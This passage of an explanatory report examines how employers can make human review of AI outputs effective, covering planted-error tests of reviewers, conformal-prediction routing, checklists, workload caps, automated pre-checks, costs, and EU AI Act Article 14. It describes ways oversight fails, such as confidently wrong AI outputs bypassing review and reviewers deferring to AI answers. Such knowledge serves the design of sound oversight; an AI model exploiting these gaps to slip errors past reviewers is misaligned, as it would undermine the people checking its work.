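With 25 planted errors each, Maya would catch about 20 and Tom about ten, which is much more convincing. Smaller differences take far longer to establish. An employer would need about 140 planted errors per person to distinguish someone who catches 80% of errors from someone who catches 70%, which would take more than six months at five a week. Rankings based on only a dozen planted errors will partly reflect luck.

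The test also has to include sound outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error without being useful. Employers therefore need to measure both the share of errors each reviewer catches and the share of good work they wrongly send back. The planted errors also need to be realistic, because a reviewer who easily spots a wrong date may still miss a plausible argument that leads to the wrong conclusion.

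### Deciding who checks what

Once an employer knows who catches more errors, it can give that person the riskier work. The evidence for this is indirect. The radiologists who read scans best alone were also the best with AI, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether assigning them the difficult scans improved results.

There is more direct evidence for choosing which outputs a person should see. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without human review, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people limited to the set were more accurate than people free to choose any answer.

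This saves reviewers' time for cases where the AI is unsure, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the only answer in the set is wrong, no reviewer sees it, and if the right answer is missing from a longer set, the reviewer can't choose it. A strict version may also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that an overseer be able to override the system in any particular situation.

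Some companies already sort work in a similar way. According to Laux, Meta's software handled much of its content moderation in 2022 and sent a smaller number of posts to people. Such a system affects how difficult a reviewer's cases are on average, and therefore how many errors that person catches. An employer that sends Maya the hardest cases and then compares her catch rate with Tom's may conclude that he is the better reviewer. To compare them fairly, the employer would have to give them some of the same outputs.

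### Changing how people check

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may search for reasons to agree with it, so a common proposal is to ask them for their own answer beforehand. Green reviewed earlier research on this measure, on training, and on requiring written reasons for overriding an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues, who draw on his review, conclude that the benefits of measures such as training and confidence scores are inconsistent.

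In the radiology experiment with altered AI answers, reading the images first also seemed to do little to stop radiologists from adopting the AI's wrong answers. Answering first may do more for people who know the subject but tend to defer to the AI, since it gives them an answer of their own to stick to. Someone like Tom, who would not have noticed the error anyway, would only record a wrong answer of his own.

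Requiring reviewers to give written reasons only when they reject an output could backfire, because it makes approval the easier choice. An employer that wants reasons should also ask for them on a random sample of approvals.

Aids can draw reviewers' attention to the right things. Explanations helped in the same radiology experiment, but confidence scores can mislead when the AI is confidently wrong. A checklist might help weaker reviewers most, just as a map of topics seemed to help the weakest students in Anand and Idan's experiment. That experiment tested learning, though, and checking AI's work may be different.

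A better checklist could help about as much as better routing. If it raised Tom's catch rate from 40% to 60%, he and Maya would catch 35 errors with an even split, one fewer than if she took the risky half. The company would also depend less on her.

### Limiting the workload

None of these measures will work if reviewers have no time to use them. Laux lists lack of time, fatigue and boredom among the reasons oversight fails. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

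At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer did not comment on more pull requests after output tripled, which may mean people will do only so much careful checking. Nobody at the company capped reviews and compared the results, so the records can't show the right workload.

A limit on reviews also forces a company to decide what to do with the excess outputs. If Maya and Tom are each limited to checking 500 outputs a week and the AI produces 1,300, the company must hold back 300, hire someone, or release some unchecked. Without a limit, the reviewers will probably check faster to get through them all, and their manager may not find out. An employer could use planted errors to find the right limit, raising the number of reviews gradually and stopping when catch rates begin to fall.

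### Automated checks before human ones

Software tests or a second AI can remove some errors before a person sees the work. Suppose an automated check in the example catches 30 of the 50 errors, and Maya and Tom split the remaining 20 evenly. At their usual rates they catch 12 of those, which brings the total to 42, almost as many as double review by people would catch in the best case.

That calculation is too optimistic if the remaining errors are the difficult ones. If Maya's and Tom's catch rates halve, they catch only six, for a total of 36. Reviewers may also relax when they know that an automated check came first, and their lapses are harder to notice because errors are rarer. An employer should therefore measure its reviewers again after adding an automated check, using errors that the check misses.

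The company that He and colleagues studied is the closest real example. The measured quality of its code held up as AI reviews spread and human review fell. But the automated reviews arrived alongside many other changes, so they may not be the reason. Article 14 also doesn't settle how much of a high-risk system's oversight may be done by software. Laux raised this question about the draft and noted that complex systems may need some combination of human and machine checking.

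### What these measures cost

Most of the measures slow work down. If each review in the example takes five minutes, single review takes 83 hours a week, about two full-time jobs, and double review takes 167. Code reviews have already become longer in firms that adopted agents. Double review also sends back more good work. If Maya and Tom each wrongly reject 4% of the 950 sound outputs, single review sends back 38 of them, and double review sends back about 74 if either person can reject an output and their mistakes are unrelated. Companies will reasonably accept the delays and extra rejections for a medical diagnosis but not for an internal memo.

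Testing can also be unfair to staff. A reviewer may do badly because of a short test, an unusually hard batch of outputs, or a busy week, and then lose interesting work or a bonus. Employers would reduce the harm by telling reviewers about the tests, giving them their results and letting them challenge particular cases. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or assign tasks according to their behavior or personal traits, so an AI tool that tests reviewers and routes work to them could itself require human oversight.

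Sending the hardest work to the best reviewer makes the company depend on that person. If Maya is away for a week, Tom catches 20 errors instead of the 36 they catch together, even if he manages to check everything. Tom also gets less practice with difficult cases, though he may have to replace her. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the same problem with AI in general, since AI now does the work that overseers need as practice to stay competent.

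Laux discusses a similar trade-off with auditors, who need time to build expertise but may grow too close to the companies that hire them. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. In the example, Tom could take the risky half one week in four. The company would catch 24 errors in that week and 36 in each of the others, an average of 33 a week, three fewer than if Maya always took it. If Maya rechecked Tom's batch and showed him what he had missed, the company would catch some of those errors and Tom could learn from them.
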